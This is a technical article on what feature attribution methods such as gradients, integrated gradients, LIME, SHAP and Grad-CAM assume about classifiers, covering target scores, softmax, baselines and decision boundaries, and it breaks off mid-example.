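# What feature attribution methods assume about neural classifiers

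## Classifiers, class regions and attribution scores

Feature attribution is a way of explaining one output of a trained machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a single input, such as a photograph or a row of patient data, and scores each feature, such as a pixel or a table column, by how much it contributed to the output. For photographs, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most later work builds on methods that took their present form between 2013 and 2017.

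Every possible input to a classifier can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, one per class, and an explanation should describe where the input lies relative to the boundaries. In a second picture, which has no boundaries, some features are associated with particular classes, as whiskers are with cats, and an explanation lists which of those features the input has. It isn't obvious which picture fits the scores that attribution methods compute, and the answer depends on some definitions.

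### From input to label

A neural classifier passes its input x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds learned constants (biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs one number per class, written zⱼ for class j. These are the class scores, or logits. They can be negative, and they have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

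pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for deer, dog and horse into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest score, here deer. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this class also has the highest probability.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Adding the same quantity to every score changes no probability or label, even if that quantity varies from input to input. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a mathematical study of decision boundaries, concludes that the probabilities determine the differences between scores, and hence the labels, but not the individual scores. This matters for attribution because several methods explain a single class score, which the classifier's predictions do not fully determine.

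A multi-label classifier instead compares each class score with its own threshold, so a photograph of a dog beside a horse can get both labels and a photograph of an empty beach can get neither.

### Three meanings of "partition"

A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts that together cover the whole set. The attribution literature applies the word, or the idea, to three different things.

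The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives that label. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) note in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that these regions partition the input space as long as the classifier gives every possible input exactly one label. This is true of any such classifier, including an untrained network with random weights. Only ties for the top score need an extra rule, such as choosing the lower-numbered class.

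The decision boundary is where those ties occur. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where zᵢ = zⱼ. With three or more classes, this definition includes inputs where the label doesn't change. At scores of 5, 2 and 2, for example, the last two classes tie, but all nearby inputs are labelled as the first class. *Dynamics to decision* therefore excludes ties between classes that don't have the highest score. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), which studies the decision boundaries of large language models, also requires the tied classes to have the highest probability.

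The class regions of a multi-label classifier can overlap and leave gaps. Treating each combination of labels as its own class restores a partition, but 20 labels then make more than a million classes.

Linear regions arise from the internal workings of a network. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), as their nonlinearity. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as the on/off pattern stays fixed, the whole network acts as one linear function plus a constant. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how this divides the input space into a finite number of convex polytopes, or flat-sided cells. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) sets out several definitions of a linear region, some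 based on the on/off patterns and others on the function the network computes.

A toy network shows that these cells differ from decision regions. It has one input x and two classes, with scores z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = 1. The network's formula changes at x = 0 but the predicted label changes at x = 1, so the cell x > 0 contains inputs with both labels, and the decision region of class 2 includes points from both cells.

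The remaining sense of the word concerns the features of a single input. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) treats explanation as splitting an input's components into a relevant set and a non-relevant rest. The relevant set should be small, and fixing it should mostly preserve the classifier's output when random values replace everything else. These two demands conflict, and the paper proves that if any distortion above zero is allowed, one cannot systematically find a relevant set much smaller than the trivial one. Keeping only the part of a heat map above a threshold is a division of this kind. It divides the pixels of one image, whereas decision regions divide the space of all possible photographs.

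### Should an explanation describe the regions?

Every single-label classifier partitions its input space into decision regions, so the existence of this partition is not evidence about how to explain a classifier. Whether an explanation should describe the partition remains an open question.

Decision boundaries determine a classifier's labels but not how strongly it favours them, although Paiton and colleagues hold that boundaries describe a classifier completely. Doubling every score in the deer example raises the probability of deer from 0.67 to 0.87 without moving any boundary. *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions* (2026) treats hard regions as an ideal case. An indicator of a hard region jumps from zero to one at the border, but a sample near the border may have a probability in between. The paper instead uses smooth, overlapping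 class functions that sum to one at every input, as softmax probabilities do.

Measured boundaries also lie close to ordinary inputs. Paiton and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image they searched for the smallest change that would alter the label, then for the smallest such change in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The changes became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction for an ordinarily trained network, and at about the twentieth for one trained to resist such manipulation. A description of the nearby boundary therefore largely describes changes that nobody can see. It may be of little use to someone who wants to know why a photograph is classified as a deer, but it would be useful to someone worried about tampering.

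Labbaf and colleagues describe regions directly, without assigning scores to features. Their "space explanation" is a logical formula over the features that guarantees a given class for every input that satisfies it. For a small network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 medical indicators, one such formula captured a relation between age and cholesterol that closely followed the decision boundary. With one of the algorithms they tried, a formula took 0.04 seconds to compute but contained 51 inequalities on average. Removing every redundant inequality left about four but raised the time to almost 17 seconds, and the same step timed out on a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs.

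Methods that do give scores differ in what they base them on. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) argues that scores should be based on the decision boundary because, in a linear two-class model, only the direction perpendicular to the boundary faithfully explains the label. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) instead compares how probable the input's feature values are within the target class and within the other classes, and needs only existing predictions from the classifier.

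### The target score

An attribution method explains one number, but a classifier with ten classes outputs ten, so the user has to choose which one to explain. The chosen number is called the target score, written f. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines attribution for any real-valued function. The definition doesn't mention classes, which enter through the choice of f. *Don't be fooled* (2023) lists LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, all defined below, as class-dependent methods, meaning that the same photograph can get one attribution map for "dog" and another for "horse".

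The choice between a class score and a probability often passes without comment. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, uses one symbol for either. They can give quite different maps, as the derivative of softmax with respect to a feature xᵢ makes plain:

∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ = pⱼ × (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

Every class appears on the right-hand side, so a pixel can raise the probability of deer by lowering the score for dog, without changing the deer score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using raw class scores to generate images typical of a class. But the subtraction in the formula has one advantage, since any quantity added to all the scores cancels out.

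Another option is the difference between two class scores, zⱼ − zₖ. It is zero exactly where the two classes tie, so it is the option most directly linked to a boundary.

### Six standard methods

In what follows, φᵢ is the attribution score of feature i.

The **input gradient** is the derivative of the target score at the input:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient of the target score with respect to a feature measures how fast the score would change if the feature changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivate its use with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance, and then approximate a deep network by a linear function near the image. Their maps show the absolute value of the gradient.

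**Gradient times input**, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) credits to Shrikumar and colleagues, multiplies this sensitivity by the feature's value, so that a feature needs both a steep slope and a sizeable value to score highly:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Both methods look at the slope in one place, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the function climbs from 0 to 1, but it goes flat at x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and the only feature in the model gets no credit. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, starts from a reference input x′, the baseline, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

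φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method assigns a feature the change in output accumulated as the feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

**LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradients. It switches parts of the input off at random, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the target score for each altered copy z. Then it fits a simple model g to the results by minimising

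Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts are on, πₓ(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The attribution scores are the coefficients of g, a simple model that behaves like the classifier near this input. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. It identified words such as "Posting" and "Host" as important. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to the dataset.

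**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the expected target score when only the features in the set S are known, and let d be the number of features. Then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The score is the average change in the expected output when feature i becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. In general the number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so exact computation is rarely feasible beyond about 20, and practical versions rely on sampling or on the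 structure of the model.

**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applies to convolutional image networks, whose inner layers keep a spatial layout. Such a layer outputs a stack of small grids Aᵏ, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the target score over the Z positions of each grid and uses the averages as weights:

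αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ (summed over positions), map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The map is bright where patterns that raise the target score are present. The ReLU discards negative values, which Selvaraju and colleagues expect to belong to other classes in the picture. For the last convolutional layer of VGG, a common network of the time, the map is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to fit the photograph.

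### Baselines and completeness

A feature's contribution is always relative to a baseline, the reference input or replacement value that stands for the feature being absent. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photographs. Other options include the average input, a blurred copy and random draws from the training data. None of these is neutral. With a black baseline, for example, integrated gradients gives a black pixel a score of zero however much the classifier relies on it, because the pixel already equals its baseline value.

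Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), because integrating the gradient along a path from x′ to x gives the total change in f. SHAP satisfies it under the name "local accuracy", with the average output E[f(z)] in place of f(x′). The input gradient and Grad-CAM do not satisfy it in general. Gradient times input does for linear models and for ReLU networks without biases, relative to a baseline of zero. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee it either.

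The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how much the methods' scores can differ even when none has made an error. The table gives the survey's results for integrated gradients and SHAP with a single baseline, and adds results calculated from the other methods' formulas. The LIME row assumes equal weights for all four on/off combinations, no complexity penalty and no constant term. In every row that has a baseline, the output rises by 1 from the baseline to the input.

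| Method | Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0), implicitly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | (0, 0) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| SHAP | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two complete methods disagree even with the same baseline. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but they also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements.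 In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they provide new lists of requirements that do uniquely identify the method.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau doubt that completeness belongs on such a list. They prove that if a method is complete, is linear in f and gives zero to features that never affect the output, then for a smooth f its scores equal the gradient times (x − x′) plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the curvature of f bounds the remainder. On nearly linear models, all such methods therefore give nearly the same scores and share any weakness of the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for completeness when the model's score is used as a number, as in estimating insurance premiums, and not just to pick the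 top label. A user who cares only about the label has less reason to require completeness.

### Localisation and faithfulness

With so many choices open, methods often disagree about real models too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where identical rankings would score 1. Researchers mostly use two standards to choose between methods.

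Localisation is how well an attribution map matches the part of the input that people know or assume contains the evidence for the class, such as the pixels inside a box drawn around a dog. A map can localise well and still misdescribe the model, as when the network recognises cows by the grass around them but the map highlights the cow.

Faithfulness is how well the attribution scores match the features' effects on the model's output. A typical test removes the highest-scoring features first and tracks how quickly the target score falls, so it too depends on the choice of what replaces them.

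## Do gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP need class regions?

Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP can all be computed without class regions. Each method explains the output of a numerical function at a given input, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether that function is a classifier. Gradients and integrated gradients also need a function whose gradient can be computed. SHAP, for example, can divide a house's predicted price between its floor area and its age, using a model that has no classes.

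The definitions in the literature are equally broad. Ribeiro and colleagues offer LIME for models that predict quantities as well as for classifiers. Sarpong and Commey make "no structural assumption" about the function they explain, and for a problem with several classes they use the score of one class as that function. Sundararajan and colleagues limit the output to values between 0 and 1, as suits a probability, but the formula for integrated gradients works without that limit.

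The impression that these methods rely on regions may come partly from a well-known drawing in the LIME paper, in which a dashed line approximates the border between a pink region and a blue one. Ribeiro and colleagues allow the target score to be either the probability of a class or a binary indicator, which is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. The drawing fits the indicator case, where LIME does approximate a nearby piece of the decision region, because the indicator encodes only the region's shape. SHAP can also explain an indicator, but gradients can't, because the indicator is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps.

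A theory of attribution can divide the input space into regions without involving classes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau divide the space into small boxes. They choose an attribution for the function that equals 1 inside one box and 0 outside it, then add up these attributions over all the boxes, weighting each by the model's output in that box. As the boxes shrink, one choice of box attribution gives each feature of a two-feature model the average output over all values of the other feature. The boxes approximate the model's function, much as thin bars approximate the area under a curve in calculus. The same boxes would work for a model that predicts house prices, which has no classes.

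So whether an attribution map tells the user anything about class regions depends on the target score.

### A feature that gets credit without affecting the label

Take a classifier with two features, two classes and these class scores:

z_A = 3x₁ + x₂

z_B = x₁ + x₂

The difference between the scores is 2x₁, so the label is A whenever x₁ is positive. x₂ has no effect on the label or the probabilities. At the input (1, 4), the scores are 7 and 5, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.88. The table shows the attributions of x₁ and x₂ at that input for four target scores. The last column uses a baseline of (0, 0). LIME has a constant term and no complexity penalty.

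| Target score | Gradient | Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Score of B | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Score of A minus score of B | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability of A | (0.21, 0) | (0.38, 0) |

When the target is the score of A, three of the methods give x₂ more credit than x₁. This is correct for that target, because x₂ added 4 to the score of A. But x₂ also added 4 to the score of B, so it had no effect on the choice between them. Anyone who reads the map as an answer to "why did the classifier choose A?" will wrongly name x₂ as the main reason.

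Lerma and Lucas (2023) note in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that if a feature raises every class score at the same rate K, the gradient of each class score with respect to that feature is K, but the gradient of each probability is zero, however large K is.

### Adding the same function to every score

More generally, adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves a softmax classifier's predictions unchanged but changes the attributions of each score. Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP are linear, meaning that the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions, so the map for each class changes by exactly the attribution of g.

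Adding −3x₁ to both scores in the example gives z_A = x₂ and z_B = x₂ − 2x₁. The new classifier makes the same predictions with the same confidence. But the gradient of A's score is now (0, 1), which assigns zero attribution to x₁, the only feature that affects the prediction.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses this argument to conclude that individual class scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Training doesn't obviously give them meaning, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities and so is the same for all the shifted versions of a classifier. Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs could produce networks that behave identically near some input but whose class-score maps rank two features in opposite orders. They don't give an example of such a pair,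 and although the predictions don't rule out extreme cases, the design of the network or the training algorithm may well do so.

Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, however they are built. The original and shifted classifiers compute the same probabilities but different class scores, so integrated gradients gives them the same attributions when applied to a probability and different ones when applied to a class score. Lerma and Lucas infer that integrated gradients has to use probabilities. That seems too strong, since the requirement applies to whichever function the user has chosen to explain. Their conclusion does follow for a user who regards two classifiers with the same probabilities as the same classifier.

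If class-score gradients can be arbitrary, it is odd that in ordinary networks they so often pick out recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation, which starts from rearranging the softmax formula:

zⱼ = log pⱼ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The last term is the same for every class, so softmax discards it. Srinivas and Fleuret propose treating exp(zⱼ) as proportional to the probability of the input and class j occurring together. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of zⱼ then shows which changes would make the input more typical of class j. On this view, the shared term measures how typical the input is of the data in general. In the two-feature example, all of x₂'s credit comes from the shared term.

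They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained an ordinary network, a second with an extra objective that pulled its implied distribution of images towards the real one, and a third with an objective that pushed the two distributions apart. Then they deleted the pixels that the gradients rated least relevant and measured how much accuracy fell. Gradients from the network with the better-matched distribution identified dispensable pixels more reliably. Even when the ordinary network classified the altered images, those gradients worked better than its own. This is evidence against the view that a gradient map describes the particular classifier it came from.

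The result is inconclusive because the better-matched network was less accurate (72.2% against 78.0%), and a network trained only to keep its gradients small, not to model the images, also did well on the deletion test. Srinivas and Fleuret still advise practitioners to avoid class-score gradients where they can.

The gradient of a probability can also be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its slope by mε, which grows without limit as m increases. Integrated gradients would average out most of such a ripple, because its rises and falls largely cancel.

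### What a probability compares

Write ∇ for the list of derivatives with respect to all the features. Since the probabilities sum to one, the softmax derivative given earlier is the same as

∇pⱼ = pⱼ Σₖ pₖ (∇zⱼ − ∇zₖ)

which is a weighted sum of comparisons between class j and each rival. A rival counts in proportion to its own probability. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.67 for deer, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse, the comparison with dog gets almost three times the weight of the comparison with horse. The resulting map mostly explains why the classifier prefers deer to dog.

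*Why Not Other Classes?* builds on this fact by tracing the softmax output, rather than the class score, back to the pixels. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) supports the claim that this yields a weighted contrast between classes, but finds weaker support for the claim that the contrast is better. All the results measure success by the effect on the class probability, which clearly favors a method that explains the probability over one that explains the class score.

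A drawback of probabilities is that their gradients shrink as the classifier becomes confident. The weights on the rival classes sum to 1 − pⱼ, so with two classes and a probability of 0.999, the gradient is only about a thousandth of the gradient of the score difference. For this reason Lerma and Lucas recommend class scores for Grad-CAM, but they favour probabilities for methods that collect gradients along a path from a baseline.

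They also tried the logarithm of the probability. Its gradient lacks the factor pⱼ, which is the same for every pixel, so the change should hardly affect a map drawn from a single gradient. In their example with a VGG19 network, the Grad-CAM maps for the probability and its logarithm were almost indistinguishable. A version of Grad-CAM that uses gradients along a path gave visibly different maps, presumably because pⱼ changes along the path.

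Experiments don't all support Lerma and Lucas's advice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants known triggers in models to test whether attribution methods find them. It reports that methods like integrated gradients do better with class scores and that Grad-CAM-type methods do better with probabilities. Both results are the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas recommend. For plain gradient methods, the better choice varied.

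With LIME, the choice also affects the fit. The original method fits a linear model to a probability, but a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses two solutions. One is to fit the class score, which has no such limits, but then the coefficients describe something further removed from the classifier's decision. The other is to squeeze the linear model's output into the range from 0 to 1, though its coefficients then no longer translate directly into changes in probability.

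### Elephants, and a dog beside a cat

Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, compared maps for targets before and after softmax on real photographs, using AlexNet, an early image network. Their method slides a window of 10 by 10 pixels over the image, replaces its contents with 20 random samples that fit the surrounding pixels, and records the average drop in the output.

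For a photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes were all types of elephant. The maps for their class scores looked much alike, because the same characteristics identify any elephant. The maps for their softmax outputs differed, and the ears decided between the types. Zintgraf and colleagues saw a similar pattern with dog breeds.

This was a visual comparison of a few images, and the two sets of maps used slightly different measures. Zintgraf and colleagues recorded the drop in the class score for the pre-softmax maps and the drop in the log odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), which compares one class with all the others combined, for the post-softmax maps. But the pattern agrees with the algebra, which applies to a modern network as much as to AlexNet.

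*Score-CAM* (2019) gives a second example. Its method, a relative of Grad-CAM, weights each inner feature map by the score the network gives when that map masks the image. The network labelled a photograph of a dog and a cat as a dog. Score-CAM's map for "cat" covered both animals when the weights were class scores, but separated the cat from the dog when they were probabilities.

Maps computed after softmax can understate features that several classes share. An elephant's trunk raises the scores of all three elephant classes, so a map for the probability of one class assigns the trunk little importance, even though it may be the main reason the network classifies the image as an elephant. A user who wants to know why the network chose an elephant over a bus could explain the combined probability of the three elephant classes. The comparisons among those classes then cancel out, leaving the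 comparison between elephants and everything else.

### Naming the rival class

Softmax determines the rival classes and their weights automatically, but a user may want to compare the predicted class with a particular rival. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes contrastive explanations from those that answer "Why P?", where P is the predicted class, and places Grad-CAM in the "Why P?" group. The simplest contrastive target is the difference between two class scores. For a linear method, explaining this difference amounts to subtracting one class's attribution map from the other's.

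*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) argues that subtraction is not enough for methods that use a baseline. It calls an explanation of why an input belongs to one class and not a specified other class "one-vs-one". In its example, apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of "apple and not orange" should point to colour. Suppose the target is the probability of apple minus that of orange, and the baseline is an all-zero image. The probability of orange is likely to stay near zero along the whole path from the baseline to the apple, so subtracting its attributions changes almost nothing.

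This part of the argument applies to probabilities but not to class scores, which can fall below zero. In the two-feature example, subtracting the class scores removed x₂ completely, even with an all-zero baseline. But Shih and colleagues are right about baselines whichever target is used. With an all-zero baseline, the attributions explain how the output changes between an all-zero image and an apple, but the user asked about the difference between an orange and an apple.

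GANMEX therefore uses an image generator to produce a baseline from the rival class. The baseline should be close to the input, look realistic and get a high probability for the rival class from the classifier being explained. To explain why a handwritten digit is classified as a 0 and not a 6, the generator should keep the C-shaped stroke on the left, erase the top-right corner and complete the lower circle. The attribution then falls on the strokes that changed.

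The generator has to be trained with the classifier. When Shih and colleagues trained a generator without the classifier and then scrambled the classifier's weights, the baselines and the maps hardly changed, so they reflected the classes in the data rather than the classifier.

To measure the improvement, Shih and colleagues used images of objects pasted onto background scenes and treated each pairing of object and scene as a class. If two classes share a scene, the explanation should fall on the object, and vice versa. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the shared part by the average in the part that differed. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio above 1 means that the shared part received more attribution per pixel. The table gives the results for integrated gradients.

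| Baseline | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero image | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Random training images of the rival class | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| GANMEX image | 0.46 | 1.03 |

GANMEX did best in both columns. But when only the scene differed, its maps still put slightly more attribution per pixel on the shared object than on the scene. Most of the improvement in that column came from using images of the rival class, since randomly chosen images of that class did nearly as well.

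One-vs-one attribution with this kind of baseline involves class regions. The baseline has to lie in the rival class's region, or at least at a point where the classifier gives that class a high probability. The scores account for the change in output between the baseline and the input, but they don't describe the shape of either class's region.

### Models that agree on labels but not on attributions

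If attributions depended only on decision regions, two classifiers with the same regions would get the same attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports a large study of a closely related question, whether models that give the same prediction also get the same explanation.

The study used 24 tabular datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other areas. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained five models, four based on decision trees and one logistic regression, with three random seeds each, making 360 models. The comparison covered only test cases where all five models gave the same label, 68% of cases on average. Thackshanaramana measured the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of each pair of models.

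Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants, XGBoost (a popular tree-based model) and logistic regression rated some of the same people as high-risk, but the largest share of the attribution went to prior convictions for XGBoost (38%) and to age for logistic regression (42%).

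Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model. A feature's SHAP score can depend on the values of other features in a tree, but not in a linear model. To rule out chance variation in training, Thackshanaramana ran a second experiment on 20 datasets with a fixed split between training and test data. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while XGBoost models trained with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.

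That perfect score is less reassuring than it looks because XGBoost, with its default settings, doesn't sample rows or columns at random, so changing the seed probably reproduces the same model. Neural networks do vary between training runs, and pairs of them fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, not far short of the 40% to 49% for pairs of different model types. Model type matters, but it is clearly not the only cause of low scores. The gap between tree-tree and tree-linear pairs also shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 when LIME replaced SHAP on five of the datasets.

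What does this imply about class regions? The models agreed on labels at the test cases, which leaves room for two other kinds of disagreement. One model might give a case a probability of 0.55 and another 0.95. And SHAP evaluates altered versions of each case, on which the models may give different labels. If SHAP explained the labels themselves, and two models gave the same label to every possible input, their SHAP scores would have to match whatever type of model they were, because SHAP uses nothing but the function's outputs and the data. The study doesn't separate these sources of disagreement, so it can't show that models with identical regions get different attributions. (The choice of target might contribute too, since common SHAP software explains log odds for XGBoost by default but probabilities for random forests.)

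A small example does show it. Compare two classifiers whose score differences, A minus B, are

2x₁ and 2x₁(1 + x₂²)

The factor in brackets is always positive, so both classifiers predict A exactly when x₁ is positive, and their decision regions are identical. At the input (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 0) for the first and (4, 4) for the second. The second gradient gives x₂ as much credit as x₁, which is correct because x₂ affects how strongly the classifier favours A, even though it can never change the label. So even the difference between two class scores, which is zero exactly on the boundary, doesn't describe the regions away from it.

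### Two ways to read a map

A map can show what raises the score of A without reference to regions or other classes. This reading makes most sense for multi-label classifiers, where each class score has its own threshold. Adding the same function to every score would change the labels there, so the shift argument does not apply, and a photograph of a dog beside a horse needs no explanation of why it is a dog rather than a horse. For single-label classifiers, the best argument for this reading is that features shared between classes are real evidence. A trunk is a large part of what makes an animal look like an African elephant, even though Asian elephants have trunks too. Similarly, when Simonyan and colleagues generated images to show what a network had learned about a class, maximising the probability gave less striking pictures than maximising the class score. The drawback of this reading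 is that a feature can get plenty of credit without favouring A over any other class, and the amount depends partly on a shared term that the predictions do not determine.

"Why A rather than B?" suits a single-label classifier better, since the classifier picks a label by comparing classes. A doctor choosing between two illnesses that both cause fever learns little from a map that highlights the fever. In its weaker sense, the question is about what makes the model favour A over B as strongly as it does, and attributing a score difference or a probability answers it without any regions. In its stronger sense, the question is about what puts the input on A's side of the boundary, which presupposes regions. The usual targets can give the wrong answer to this stronger question. For the classifier with the factor (1 + x₂²), they can credit x₂, even though changing x₂ can't move the input across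 the boundary. This problem disappears on the boundary itself, where x₁ = 0, because the gradients of both score differences point purely along x₁ there.

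## Boundary attributions: explaining a label by the nearest class boundary

Some researchers treat the partition itself as the thing to explain. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) state that the meaning of a multi-class classifier lies in how it partitions the input space and, most critically, in its decision boundary. They need a definition of meaning because they want to split a trained network into smaller components, each responsible for some of the classes, without changing its behaviour. Matching test accuracy isn't enough to show that the behaviour is unchanged, since two networks can score alike on a test set and have quite different boundaries. They therefore require the components to reproduce the original network's labels, with few exceptions, at inputs close to the boundary. Language networks mostly met this requirement, but image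 networks often did not.

On this view, a classifier's meaning doesn't include its confidence. That suits an engineer who wants to replace one network with another, but explaining a single prediction is a different task. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue for using the boundary there too, because they think an explanation should identify the features that the classifier uses to place an input on its side of the boundary.

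### Why the gradient can point to the wrong boundary

Wang and colleagues start with a linear classifier for two classes, whose label depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is the flat surface where f is zero, and the weight vector w is its normal, which means it is perpendicular to the surface. They argue that only the normal faithfully explains the label, because any other direction that leads across the boundary combines the normal with a movement parallel to the boundary, which has no effect on the label. The gradient of a linear model equals w at every input, so both the plain gradient and the averaged gradient in integrated gradients already describe the boundary.

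A ReLU network follows a single linear formula within each linear region, or cell, of its input space. The cells meet at borders where a hidden unit switches on or off. Each border is straight within a cell of the earlier layers but can bend where it enters the next cell. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) shows that the decision boundary of a two-class network is the same kind of border for the final output unit, so it consists of flat pieces, at most one per cell. The method computes the cells and the decision boundary exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 cells for VGG16, a network with 138 million weights.

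A cell that contains no piece of the boundary still has a gradient. Setting the cell's formula to zero defines a flat surface, but this surface lies outside the cell, where the formula no longer applies. The gradient is normal to this surface, which may not be part of any class boundary. The gradient can be trusted if the surface is closer to the input than the edge of the cell is. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the formula then gives the true distance to the nearest boundary.

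A small example shows how badly the gradient can fail. Suppose a classifier predicts class A whenever this function is positive:

f(x) = min(3x₁, 1 + ReLU(x₂))

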